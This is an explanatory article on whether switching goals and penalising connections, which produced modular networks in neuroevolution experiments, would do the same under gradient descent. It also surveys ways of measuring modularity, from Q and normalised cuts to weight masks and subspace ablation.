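# Whether varying goals and connection costs make gradient-trained networks modular

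## The evolutionary experiments and the question they raise

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small, similar units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own factor, called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve to produce a single number, which goes on to other units. A weight near zero means that one unit hardly affects the next, and a large weight, positive or negative, means a strong connection. Units usually sit in layers, with the inputs at one end, the output at the other and hidden layers in between.

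A network has structural modularity when its units form groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. It has functional modularity when different parts carry out different computations, so that an experimenter can disable one computation and spare another. Engineers design most complicated machines to be modular. Networks found by automatic search usually are not, but two sets of simulated evolution experiments, published in 2005 and 2013, produced modular networks without a designer specifying the modules. The 2005 experiments repeatedly changed the goal, and the 2013 experiments penalized networks for their connections.

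### Two ways to search for weights

Training a network means looking for weights that make its loss small. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones over a set of examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights and computes the slope of the loss for each one, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. It then moves all the weights a small step downhill and repeats the process. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, computes these slopes efficiently even for billions of weights, and nearly all current AI models are trained with some version of this procedure.

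An evolutionary algorithm doesn't use gradients. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual cycle in the textbook *Neuroevolution*. The program starts with a population of random candidates and scores each one with a fitness function, which is like a loss function except that higher is better. Candidates with high scores have a better chance of becoming parents. Their offspring are copies with random changes (mutations), and some algorithms also combine pieces of two parents. The new generation replaces all or part of the old one, and the cycle repeats until a candidate scores well enough or the generations run out. When the candidates are neural networks, the method is called neuroevolution.

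Gradient descent typically keeps one network and shifts all of its weights slightly at every step, while neuroevolution keeps many networks and changes a few things in each, sometimes drastically. For example, a mutation can delete a connection. Because selection depends only on the final score, the experimenter can reward or penalize anything a program can count, whether or not it is differentiable.

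### Goals that share their parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science, published the 2005 experiments as *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. Earlier simulations of evolution had nearly always ended in tangled designs that could not be separated into modules, as Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) recount in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Tangled solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score better.

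Kashtan and Alon evolved both neural networks and logic circuits. The neural networks had to solve the retina task, a small vision problem whose input is a grid of pixels four wide and two high. Each pixel is on or off, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible images. The left and right halves of the grid have four pixels each, so each half can show 16 patterns, some of which count as an object. Clune, Mouret and Lipson, who later reused the task in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), explain that the list of objects differs slightly between the two halves. Under the goal "L and R", the network must answer yes when both halves show an object and no otherwise. Under "L or R", it must answer yes when at least one half does.

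Both goals contain the same two subproblems, whether there is an object on the left and whether there is one on the right, and differ only in how the network has to combine the answers. A network can therefore solve either goal with one detector for each half and a small final stage that combines their outputs. It doesn't have to use this structure, since its score depends only on its 256 answers. No network can satisfy both goals at once, because the correct answer for an image with an object on only one side is no under "L and R" and yes under "L or R".

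The goals for the logic circuits were related in the same way. The circuits consisted of NAND gates, whose output is false only when both inputs are true. One goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal had OR in place of AND. The two goals require different answers for eight of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for the old goal is wrong for half the inputs under the new one.

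With a fixed goal, evolution produced compact, non-modular circuits. Kashtan and colleagues show a typical one with 10 gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations, evolution typically produced modular circuits. Their example has 11 gates in three modules: two that each compute an XOR, and a third that computes AND or OR depending on the current goal. After each switch, a mutation that rewired the modules spread quickly through the population, and the circuits soon met the new goal. The modular circuit is one gate larger than it needs to be for either goal alone, but it can switch between goals with little rewiring.

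According to the summary in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012), the neural networks also became modular under varying goals but not under a fixed goal. Kashtan and Alon named the regime "modularly varying goals" because the goal changes repeatedly but is always built from the same subgoals. The shared subgoals are essential, since modularity did not appear when the experimenters switched between unrelated random goals, and evolution mostly failed to keep up.

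Lorenz and colleagues report that even systems that started out modular quickly lost their modularity when they evolved under a fixed goal. Kashtan and colleagues explain that so many possible mutations connect one module to another that almost always at least one of them raises fitness a little, and selection then keeps it. So in these experiments, continued variation in the goal maintains modularity, and the measured modularity depends on how long ago the goal last changed.

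Populations also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations when the goal kept changing than when it stayed fixed. In follow-up simulations of logic circuits from 2007, the speed-up, meaning the time under a fixed goal divided by the time under varying goals, grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time under a fixed goal. If one problem took ten times as long as another under a fixed goal, its speed-up would be about five times as large, and it would take only about twice as long as the other under varying goals. Kashtan and Alon's group proposed, according to Lorenz and colleagues' review, that a change of goal can move a population away from a local peak where it would otherwise get stuck.

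### A price on connections

Switching the goal every few generations between carefully matched alternatives is a rather special arrangement, and Clune and colleagues tested a pressure that works without it. They kept the goal fixed at "L and R" and compared two treatments. In one, selection depended only on performance, measured as the percentage of the 256 images that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also depended on a connection cost, by default the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and the output had fixed positions on a plane, and the program placed the hidden units where they made this sum smallest.

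These tiny networks had three hidden layers of at most eight, four and two units, so they had at most 106 connections. Each weight could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. A mutation could add a connection, remove one, or move a weight or a unit's threshold by one step. Clune and colleagues ran each treatment 50 times, with a population of 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations in each run.

The experimenters gave connection cost less weight than performance. To choose a parent, the algorithm compared two random networks, and 75 per cent of the time it considered only performance. The other 25 per cent of the time it also considered cost, and a network won if it was no worse on either measure and better on at least one. If neither network won, the algorithm chose the one whose combination of performance and cost was rarer in the population. The results held when the experimenters used other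 percentages.

They measured modularity with Q, which scores a division of a network into groups. Q is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. A computer searches for the division with the highest Q, and that value is the network's modularity score.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
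| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with two units that solve the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "L and R" to "L or R" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "L or R" to "L and R" | 222.5 | 12 |

The difference in Q is large, although the median with the cost is not very precise (its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.45, against 0.16 to 0.19 without the cost). Clune and colleagues count the separation of left and right inputs as functional modularity, but strictly it describes the wiring. The pairs of units that each solve one subproblem are better evidence that different parts do different jobs. These pairs appeared in well under half of the runs, so a high Q did not guarantee that the network divided the subproblems cleanly between its parts.

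The connection cost improved performance, which is surprising at first because it is an extra constraint. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to get right, and that a mutation in a modular network disrupts less of the rest of the network. They also ran a separate search for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores appeared throughout this range, including at high cost and low modularity, so selection for performance alone does not push a population toward modularity. Below a certain cost, however, the perfect networks with lower costs were also more modular. Selection for low cost moved populations into this low-cost, modular region, which the runs without it never reached.

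For the adaptation test, the experimenters collected 50 networks from each treatment that performed perfectly on the old goal, switched the goal and counted the generations until performance was perfect again. Starting all the networks from perfect performance makes the comparison fairer. But the networks that had evolved with a connection cost were also smaller, and the cost still applied to them after the switch. The difference between 3 generations and 65 is therefore the joint effect of modularity, small size and the continuing connection cost, which the experiment does not separate.

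Several controls help isolate the effect of the connection cost. Replacing the cost with a random number as the second objective did not have the same effect, so the benefit does not come simply from having two objectives. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not make the networks sparser or more modular, so selection is needed to produce the effect. Penalizing only the number of connections gave much the same result as penalizing their length. Shuffling the positions of the input pixels left Q at 0.35, not significantly different from the standard set-up, so the effect does not depend on the left pixels lying next to each other. The main results also held when the weights were real numbers and mutations changed them by random amounts, a set-up a little closer to an ordinary neural network.

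In another control, Clune and colleagues gave the networks a task with no useful split. The networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, which depends on the whole retina. The connection cost raised Q there too, though to a lower level than on the retina task. Part of the increase therefore comes from penalizing connections, whatever the task, and a higher Q under a connection cost does not by itself show that the network's modules match the parts of the problem.

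When Clune and colleagues tested both pressures in the same system, varying the goals at the best rate produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did under a fixed goal, and combining the two produced more than either alone. When the goals switched slowly, varying them became much less effective, but the connection cost did not. Later studies found that the connection cost also worked on other problems. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) reported that networks evolved with a connection cost became hierarchical as well as modular, while those evolved without one did not become hierarchical even when the task was. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, a study of evolved networks that also learn during their simulated lives, the connection cost raised both modularity and performance across 100 runs per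 treatment.

### Evolution, or any optimiser?

The textbook by Risi and colleagues presents both findings as lessons about how brains may have evolved. Other readers have applied them to neural networks in general. For example, the forum post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization* cites both studies for the claim that modular networks are more adaptable, and treats this as true of neural networks however they are made. Extending the findings this way needs an argument, because both studies produced their networks through mutation and selection, and almost no network in practical use is made that way.

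The best argument for taking it comes from a model that Kashtan and colleagues published in 2009. The model has no population. It evolves a matrix A, a square table of numbers that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. The entries of A change at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. Fitness falls with the squared error of the output and, much more weakly, with the sum of the squared entries of A.

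In the smallest case, A is a 2 × 2 matrix. Suppose the goal is for the input (1, 1) to give the output (1, 1). The first row of A must then satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, which has a line of solutions. The solution with the lowest connection cost is (½, ½), which mixes the two inputs. The modular solution is (1, 0), where the first output depends only on the first input, and its connection cost is twice as high. Under a fixed goal, the matrix settles on the mixed solution. Suppose instead that the goal alternates with a second one, for (1, −1) to give (1, −1). The second goal requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, and the two lines cross only at (1, 0). Each goal pulls the matrix toward its own line, so alternating between them brings it to (1, 0). If the switching stops, the matrix drifts back to the mixed solution, just as the evolved systems lost their modularity under a fixed goal.

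So switching can create modularity with no population and no mutation. But in this linear model, unlike in the retina task, a single matrix satisfies both goals, and fast switching gives the same result as maximising the average of the two fitness functions. The alternation only supplies gradually the information that a single larger training set could supply all at once. In the retina task and the logic circuits, the goals contradict each other, so the network has to change at every switch. Modularity there has to arise because modular networks change more easily between the goals, and the linear model does not test whether a gradient method responds to that advantage.

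Evidence from networks that learn is less encouraging. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan penalised connection length in networks with a particular learning algorithm and got more modularity. A later attempt with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the effect. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) observed in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that gradient descent on large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular, because they are a tiny fraction of all solutions. Kashtan and colleagues had said nearly the same about evolution under a fixed goal. Without intervention, gradient descent and evolution thus fail in a similar way, so the same remedies might work for both.

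Varying goals and connection costs might not make gradient-trained networks modular. Neuroevolution can remove a connection in a single mutation and keep the change if it improves fitness. Gradient descent has to shrink the weight gradually, and the number of connections gives it no gradient to follow. An evolving population can also keep several designs at once while the goal changes, and at least one attempt to repeat the switched-goal experiment with gradient descent has failed. The evolutionary experiments therefore leave open whether changing goals and connection costs promote modularity under any optimiser or only under mutation and selection.

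## How modularity is measured

Clune and colleagues' connection cost raised the modularity score Q even on a task with no useful split, so a claim that some pressure makes gradient-trained networks modular depends on how modularity is measured. Structural measures use only the weights, while functional measures often require running the network with some parts disabled, and a network can score high on one kind and low on the other.

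### Q and its normalised form

Q applies to a graph, which is a set of points with edges between some of them. For a given division of the points into groups,

Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the number of edges in the whole graph, e is the number of edges inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's points. A point's degree is the number of edges that meet there. The term e/m is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The term (d/2m)² is the share that chance would put there if every point kept its degree but the edges otherwise joined points at random.

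Two triangles joined by a single edge form a network of six points and seven edges. The natural division puts each triangle in its own group. Each group has three edges inside it, and its degrees add up to 7 out of 14, so Q = 2(3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. Putting all six points in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. With g groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. A Q of 0.45 is therefore close to the maximum for a network with two modules but only half the maximum for a network with ten.

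The formula also corrects only partly for chance. Its second term corrects for chance in one fixed division, but a network's score comes from its best division, and even a random graph has some division that scores well. The six points in the example can be wired in 54 ways that preserve every point's degree and never join the same two points twice. The best Q averages 0.18 over these 54 graphs. Six of them are again two triangles joined by an edge, so a score of 0.36 would occur by chance one time in nine.

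A null model is a comparison network that shows what score chance alone would give. Kashtan and Alon built one into their measure, and Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, give the formula:

Qₘ = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Q_real is the network's score. Q_rand is the average score of randomised networks with the same degrees (Parter and colleagues used a hundred), and Q_max is the highest possible score for M modules, 1 − 1/M. Qₘ is 0 for a network no more modular than the randomised ones and 1 for a perfectly modular network. For the two triangles, Qₘ is (0.357 − 0.185) / (0.5 − 0.185), or about 0.55.

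The correction can be large in real networks too. *Modular co-evolution of metabolic networks* reports a Q of 0.887 for the human metabolic network, but an average of 0.780 for 50 randomised versions of it. The difference is 19 standard deviations, so the modularity is real, but most of the raw score is not evidence for it. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* explains that the problem is worst in sparse networks, because groups that are better connected than the rest appear by chance more easily when there are few connections. A connection cost makes networks sparse, so tests of its effect have to compare the resulting networks with equally sparse random ones.

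### From weights to a graph

The weights in a neural network vary in size and sign, so measuring modularity requires a rule for turning them into graph edges. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) make every neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs, and set the strength of each edge to the absolute value of its weight. They leave out the biases, which are constants added to each neuron's weighted sum of inputs.

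Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q. For each group, they divide the total strength of the edges that leave the group by the total degree of its neurons (a neuron's degree is the summed strength of its edges), then add up the results. In the example with the two triangles, one edge leaves each group and each group has a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Unlike Q, the n-cut is lower when a network is more modular. They usually divide a network into 12 groups, and their fully connected networks have an n-cut between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

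Checking every possible division would take far too long, so they use spectral clustering. The method starts from the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the matrix of edge strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. For the two triangles, the first eigenvector is constant and the second is positive on one triangle and negative on the other. Twelve such eigenvectors give each neuron 12 coordinates, and the k-means algorithm groups the neurons that lie close together.

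Filan and colleagues build a null model by shuffling the weights within each layer 50 times and computing the n-cut of every shuffled network. This separates absolute clusterability, which is a low n-cut, from relative clusterability, which is a lower n-cut than the shuffled networks have. The two measures differed in an experiment where networks received two small images side by side. Some networks received images from the same class, while others received unrelated images and had to add their class numbers, which they could do by processing each image separately and then combining the results. The networks with unrelated images were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but not in absolute terms. The null model also matters when judging whether pruned networks are modular, because removing weights lowers the n-cut by itself.

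Both scores can be misleading. Filan and colleagues sometimes got an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, which doesn't show whether most of the network is modular. They retrained those networks until the problem went away. The graph also omits biases and the signs of weights, which affect the computation. A unit with a very negative bias may never become active, yet its connections count in full. Two strong connections with opposite signs may cancel each other, but their absolute values add up.

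### How much separation the wiring needs

Structural modularity ought to encourage different groups of units to do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this by building networks with modular wiring and then checking whether the modules took on different functions. Because the wiring was imposed, the experiment shows how modular wiring affects function but not whether it would emerge in training.

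Their network has two modules of 100 units each. Every unit connects to all the others in its own module, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exists in each direction. The share of connections inside modules is then 1/(1 + p), and the share expected by chance is one half, so Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2. Q ranges from 0, when the modules are fully connected to each other, to nearly 0.5, when a single connection runs in each direction.

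Each module receives its own handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network has to report one of them, and otherwise it has to report the other. The task is very well suited to specialisation, because a module can do its part by recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit that indicates whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digit a module's output identified, located the weights that mattered for each digit, and checked how strongly a module's activity depended on each digit. On the readout and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which leaves about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the weight measure, it rose substantially only above about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, where about 18 per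 cent of the possible connections between modules exist, there was little or no specialisation on any measure.

The networks that Clune and colleagues evolved with a connection cost had a median Q of 0.42. They differ in size and number of modules from the networks discussed above, so the thresholds do not apply to them directly, but the comparison makes it less surprising that fewer than half of the evolved networks contained a clean pair of detectors.

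A later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used modules of 25 units and replaced the weight measure with an ablation test, which silences one module and checks which digit the network can no longer read. Specialisation was again weak even when Q was above 0.4. It increased when the modules had fewer units or fewer connections between them. When both modules saw both digits, the number of units mattered most, and specialisation appeared at about the size where one module could no longer recognise both digits alone. It disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because one could then be inferred from the other. It also changed during a single run of the network, and could collapse as soon as the modules began to communicate over many connections. A module's specialisation therefore depends on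 the task, the size of the network and when it is measured, as well as on the wiring.

### Finding the weights behind a function

The weight measure in the 2021 experiment is a variant of a method that starts from a network's function instead of its connections. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that units often do little more than carry signals. Two computations can pass through the same unit while using different weights, so a method that groups units can miss a separation among the weights.

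In one method, researchers train a network on a full task and freeze its weights. They then choose a subtask and give every weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9. At each step, the program draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, multiplies the weights by the mask and computes the loss on the subtask. Gradient descent adjusts only the probabilities, and a penalty pushes each one down unless the weight is useful. (A jump from 0 to 1 has no slope, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.) At the end, the weights with a probability above one half form the module for that subtask. Researchers can then invert the mask to remove those weights and test what the rest of the network can do without them.

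In one test a network had to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair.

| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only the module for pair 1 | 100% | 1% |
| All except the module for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Only the module for pair 2 | 1% | 100% |
| All except the module for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |

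This is a double dissociation, because removing each module harms its own task and largely spares the other, so the network is modular by the functional definition. But both modules do the same job, and an engineer would have built one adder and used it twice. A clear double dissociation therefore doesn't show that the network has divided its problem sensibly. When the network had to either add or multiply two numbers through the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to specialise but do not reuse their modules, and that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the computations are alike.

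Measuring modularity with masks also requires a null model. A search over masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in a random, untrained network, because choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. Béna and Goodman found that masks performed much better on their trained networks than on random ones.

### Grouping units by cause or by effect

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, also use Q, but calculate it from the similarities between pairs of units in a layer instead of from weights. They treat each similarity as an edge strength and search for the division of units with the highest Q.

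Measures of similarity between units are either upstream or downstream. Upstream measures compare what drives the units, based on whether their activities vary together across inputs or respond to the same small changes in the input. Downstream measures compare what the units affect, for example whether small changes in their activity move the outputs in the same way. Another downstream measure uses the second derivative of the loss, ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, which is large when the effect of changing unit i depends on the value of unit j.

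The experimenters trained more than 300 networks to recognise handwritten digits. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so training did not produce it. In these networks, units that respond to the same things do not necessarily contribute to the same outputs, so "the modules of the network" has no single meaning even within one layer. The choice of task may partly explain the disagreement between the two families, since it isn't clear that recognising digits has a modular solution.

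Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, raised Q more than any other treatment in the basic experiment. Lange and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They attribute the result to dropout turning units into near-copies of each other, so that a spare is available when one is off. Groups of copies give a high Q, but an engineer would call this redundancy rather than modularity. Lange and colleagues also doubt that the chance term in Q, which comes from the study of random connections, is the right baseline for similarities between units. They describe their scores as only a proxy for modular design.

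### Measuring shared information

Since neural networks process information, another idea is to count the bits that pass between their parts. The mutual information of two units B and C is

I(B; C) = Σ p(b, c) log₂ [ p(b, c) / (p(b) p(c)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values that the units can take. It is zero when the value of one unit says nothing about the value of the other. A modular network would have a lot of mutual information within its modules and little between them.

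Two units can share information without exchanging any. Suppose that in the retina task objects always appeared on both sides or on neither, equally often. Two unconnected detectors, one for each side, would then share one full bit because their outputs would always match. Subtracting the information both units get from the input does not solve this problem. In an ordinary network the input determines the activity of every unit, so the subtraction removes everything, including results that B computes and passes to C.

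Researchers have proposed an intervention in which the experimenter sets B to values drawn from its usual range but unrelated to the current input, and measures how much C responds. This counts only B's influence on C. The researchers have no proof that it is the right quantity, and they are least sure about which values B should take. Measuring a network's modularity this way would also require comparing many possible divisions of the network, which takes far too much computation for a large one.

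### Modules that are not groups of neurons

All the methods so far assign whole units or single weights to modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that this can hide a separation between computations. The activity of a layer with 256 units is a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit, but a computation may use a direction that lies between the axes. A set of such directions spans a subspace, and two computations can occupy different subspaces even if every unit takes part in both.

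They look for such subspaces by multiplying the activity by a matrix M and splitting the result into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. They define three levels of modularity, which differ in the matrices allowed for M.

- At the unit level, M may only reorder the units, so each block is a set of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, M may be any rotation, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to each other.
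- At the linear level, M may be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others, so the subspaces may be at other angles.

The levels are nested because every reordering is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and every rotation is an invertible matrix. A network that is modular at the unit level is therefore also modular at the other two.

In the experiments on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, training adjusts M until a simple readout can get the answers to task A from block A and the answers to task B from block B. This shows that a block contains the right information, but not that the network uses it. The ablation test checks for use. At every time step the program applies M, sets one block to zero, converts the result back to unit activities and lets the network continue. The score is the double dissociation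 index:

DDI = the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − the larger of the two unintended drops,

with negative results counted as zero. If removing block A costs task A 60 points of accuracy and task B 10, and removing block B costs task B 50 points and task A 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The main test used networks of 256 units trained on 11 small cognitive tasks at once, a set-up taken from an earlier study of multitask networks. In one task, called Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, called DM1, it must report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues compared networks with two activation functions, which convert a unit's summed input into its output. Softplus stays near zero for negative inputs and rises almost in a straight line for positive ones. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Both kinds of network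 got more than 95 per cent of answers right on every task.

| DDI for Anti and DM1 | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal level | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear level | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, sorting the units by how much their activity varied in each task was enough to separate the two tasks. In the tanh networks, the same procedure failed completely and a more thorough search over sets of units scored only 0.08, but the tasks did separate once M could mix the units. The scores depend on how well the search for M went, which is probably why the linear score for softplus is slightly below the orthogonal one, even though the linear level also allows every rotation.

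The evidence suggests that the matrix used at the linear level is not so flexible that it can separate anything. When the two tasks shared a computation, for example when one was DM1 and the other was DM1 with a delay, the index never exceeded 0.06 at the linear level, whatever the settings. Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. These networks scored near zero at the unit and orthogonal levels, but about 0.28 at the linear level with subspaces of 15 dimensions. Random matrices with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and matrices fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01.

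The same networks show why an ablation test is necessary. One direction in the activity predicted motion strength quite well, and another did the same for colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An experimenter who only looked for information about motion or colour would have mistaken these directions for the modules.

The results for larger, pretrained models are weaker evidence, because Saha and colleagues did not measure how disabling part of a model affects its performance. They tested whether images close together in one subspace share their content, and whether those close together in the other share their artistic style. In the image model Swin-Base, searching the style subspace returned images of the same style 1.1 times as often as searching the content subspace at the unit level, 7.2 times at the orthogonal level and 16.1 times at the linear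 level. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. In small language models, grammar and meaning also separated much better when the matrix could mix units. The separation in the image model vanished when the labels were shuffled. These results show that the information is separable, but whether the models could lose one ability and keep the other remains untested.

### Two computations rotated across all neurons

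Saha and colleagues mention a case on which the measures disagree, in which a rotation spreads two independent computations over every neuron but keeps their subspaces separate. The smallest example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and each unit passes on the sum it receives unchanged. Hidden unit a carries the first input to the first output, and hidden unit b carries the second input to the second output. The network has four connections, each with a weight of 1.

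Replacing the hidden units with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 turns the axes by 45 degrees. All eight possible connections now exist, with weights of 0.71 or −0.71. The network still computes the same outputs, because (u + v)/√2 = a and (u − v)/√2 = b. In this example, each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Measure | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Q of the best division | 0.5 | 0 |
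| Normalised cut with two groups | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual information between the hidden units | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Removing one hidden unit | One output fails, the other is intact | Both outputs drop to zero for half of the inputs |
| Weight masks for the two outputs | No shared weights | No shared weights |
| Removing the direction that carries one input | One output fails, the other is intact | One output fails, the other is intact |

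After the rotation, a perfectly modular network no longer scores as modular on measures that rely on wiring or single units, but its result on the subspace test is unchanged. The similarity measures of Lange and colleagues are not very informative when each computation has only one unit. With several units per computation, a dense rotation generally makes the groups less distinct, because every unit then responds to both inputs and affects both outputs.

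Weight masks still work here because each weight connects to an input or an output that belongs to only one of the computations. If the network had a second hidden layer, rotated by a different angle, the weights between the two hidden layers would generally contribute to both computations. A mask can only keep or remove a whole weight, so masking would show these weights as shared.

Whether the rotated network should count as modular depends on the purpose. It is not structurally modular, and it lacks the advantages that the evolutionary experiments attributed to modules. It has twice as many connections as the original, and changing any single weight between the inputs and the hidden units disturbs both outputs. But it is functionally modular, since an experimenter who knows the right directions can disable one computation without affecting the other. That may be enough for someone who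 wants to understand or edit a trained network, although the method of Saha and colleagues requires them to name the two computations in advance.

If a network has a low Q after gradient training with switched goals or connection costs, its wiring has not split into groups, but its computations may still be separate in subspaces that Q cannot detect. A double dissociation between subspaces is not evidence that switching goals or adding connection costs changed the wiring, as each did in the evolved networks.

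## Switching goals during training

It is easy to switch goals under gradient descent. Researchers train a network on one goal for a while, then change the labels or the loss function and continue training from the same weights. It is harder to predict which goal changes will produce modules, and few people have tested such predictions.

### What makes a change of goal modular

Kashtan and Alon built their goals from explicit subgoals but gave no general rule for deciding whether two goals share subgoals. In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme for newcomers to the field, proposed one. Under this rule, a change from one loss function to another is modular if there are two networks of the same design, one perfect on the first loss and the other on the second, whose weights differ only inside a single submodule.

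The retina task meets this condition. Suppose each detector sends 1 when it finds an object and 0 when it doesn't, and a final unit adds the two signals and switches on when the sum is above a threshold. The network computes "L and R" perfectly with a threshold of 1.5 and "L or R" perfectly with a threshold of 0.5, so the two solutions differ only in that number.

One reader objected that the condition is too easy to meet, because networks usually have far more weights than their task requires. If a tenth of the weights is enough to solve either of two unrelated goals, the other nine tenths can go unused and have the same values in both solutions. The two networks then differ only in the tenth they use, so the change between the goals counts as modular, as would almost any other change. The team accepted the objection. Requiring the unchanged part to matter to the output might fix the problem,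 perhaps by measuring how much information the two share, but the team had no such measure.

The linear model of Kashtan and colleagues uses a stricter condition. A goal's inputs and outputs must split into groups so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. Most goals with more than two inputs and outputs fail this condition, and so does the retina task, because its single output depends on both halves of the image. So neither definition picks out exactly the goals used in the 2005 experiments.

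Even a sound definition would show only that modular solutions exist, not that training would find them. The team expected training to find them because an optimiser should adapt faster to a new goal when it has fewer weights to change, and set out to test this on the retina task.

### The failed attempt to repeat the retina experiment

The team used mutation and selection, as Kashtan and Alon had, so its result is not evidence about gradient descent. It alternated the goal between "L and R" and "L or R" and compared the resulting networks with ones evolved under a fixed goal. Neither set was modular. Changing the mutation rate, the population size or the selection method did not change this result.

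The team said the replication had "mostly failed", and "mostly" is a fair qualification. The team chose parents by a simpler scheme than the 2005 paper's, assuming that such details shouldn't matter if the effect is general. It also didn't test the logic circuits, which provide the clearest published examples of modules under varying goals.

Clune and colleagues had earlier found that switching goals made their own evolved retina networks more modular, at least when the goals switched at the right rate. So the effect has appeared outside Kashtan and Alon's laboratory, but it seems to depend on details of the set-up. One of these may be a limit on network size. Chen and Murata (2020), in *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, point out that the 2005 algorithm also penalised networks with more than a threshold number of components. This penalty is a mild form of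 connection cost, and an attempt to replicate the result without it might fail for that reason alone.

Alternating targets have also failed to produce modules in other evolved systems. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a 2015 simulation of gene networks whose target pattern of activity kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, or when only half of the genes counted towards the changing target. An earlier gene-network model had produced modules from two partly overlapping targets, but its networks had to meet both targets at once instead of one after the other.

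The AI Safety Camp team offered two explanations for its result. The first is that switching hundreds of times between the same two goals selects for networks that are good at that particular switch. A modular network can move between "and" and "or" by changing a few weights, but some of the enormous number of non-modular networks may need even less change. A modular network would have an advantage over them if the goal changed in some new way. This explanation would also fit the 2013 connection-cost experiment, where modular networks adapted faster to a switch they had not encountered before.

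The second possible explanation is that the team's algorithm couldn't find the modular solutions. The results fit both explanations. One test would be to start the population from a hand-built modular network and see whether non-modular networks displace it under alternating goals. If they did, the modular solution would be getting outcompeted even when the algorithm didn't have to find it. If it survived, the problem would be the algorithm's failure to find it.

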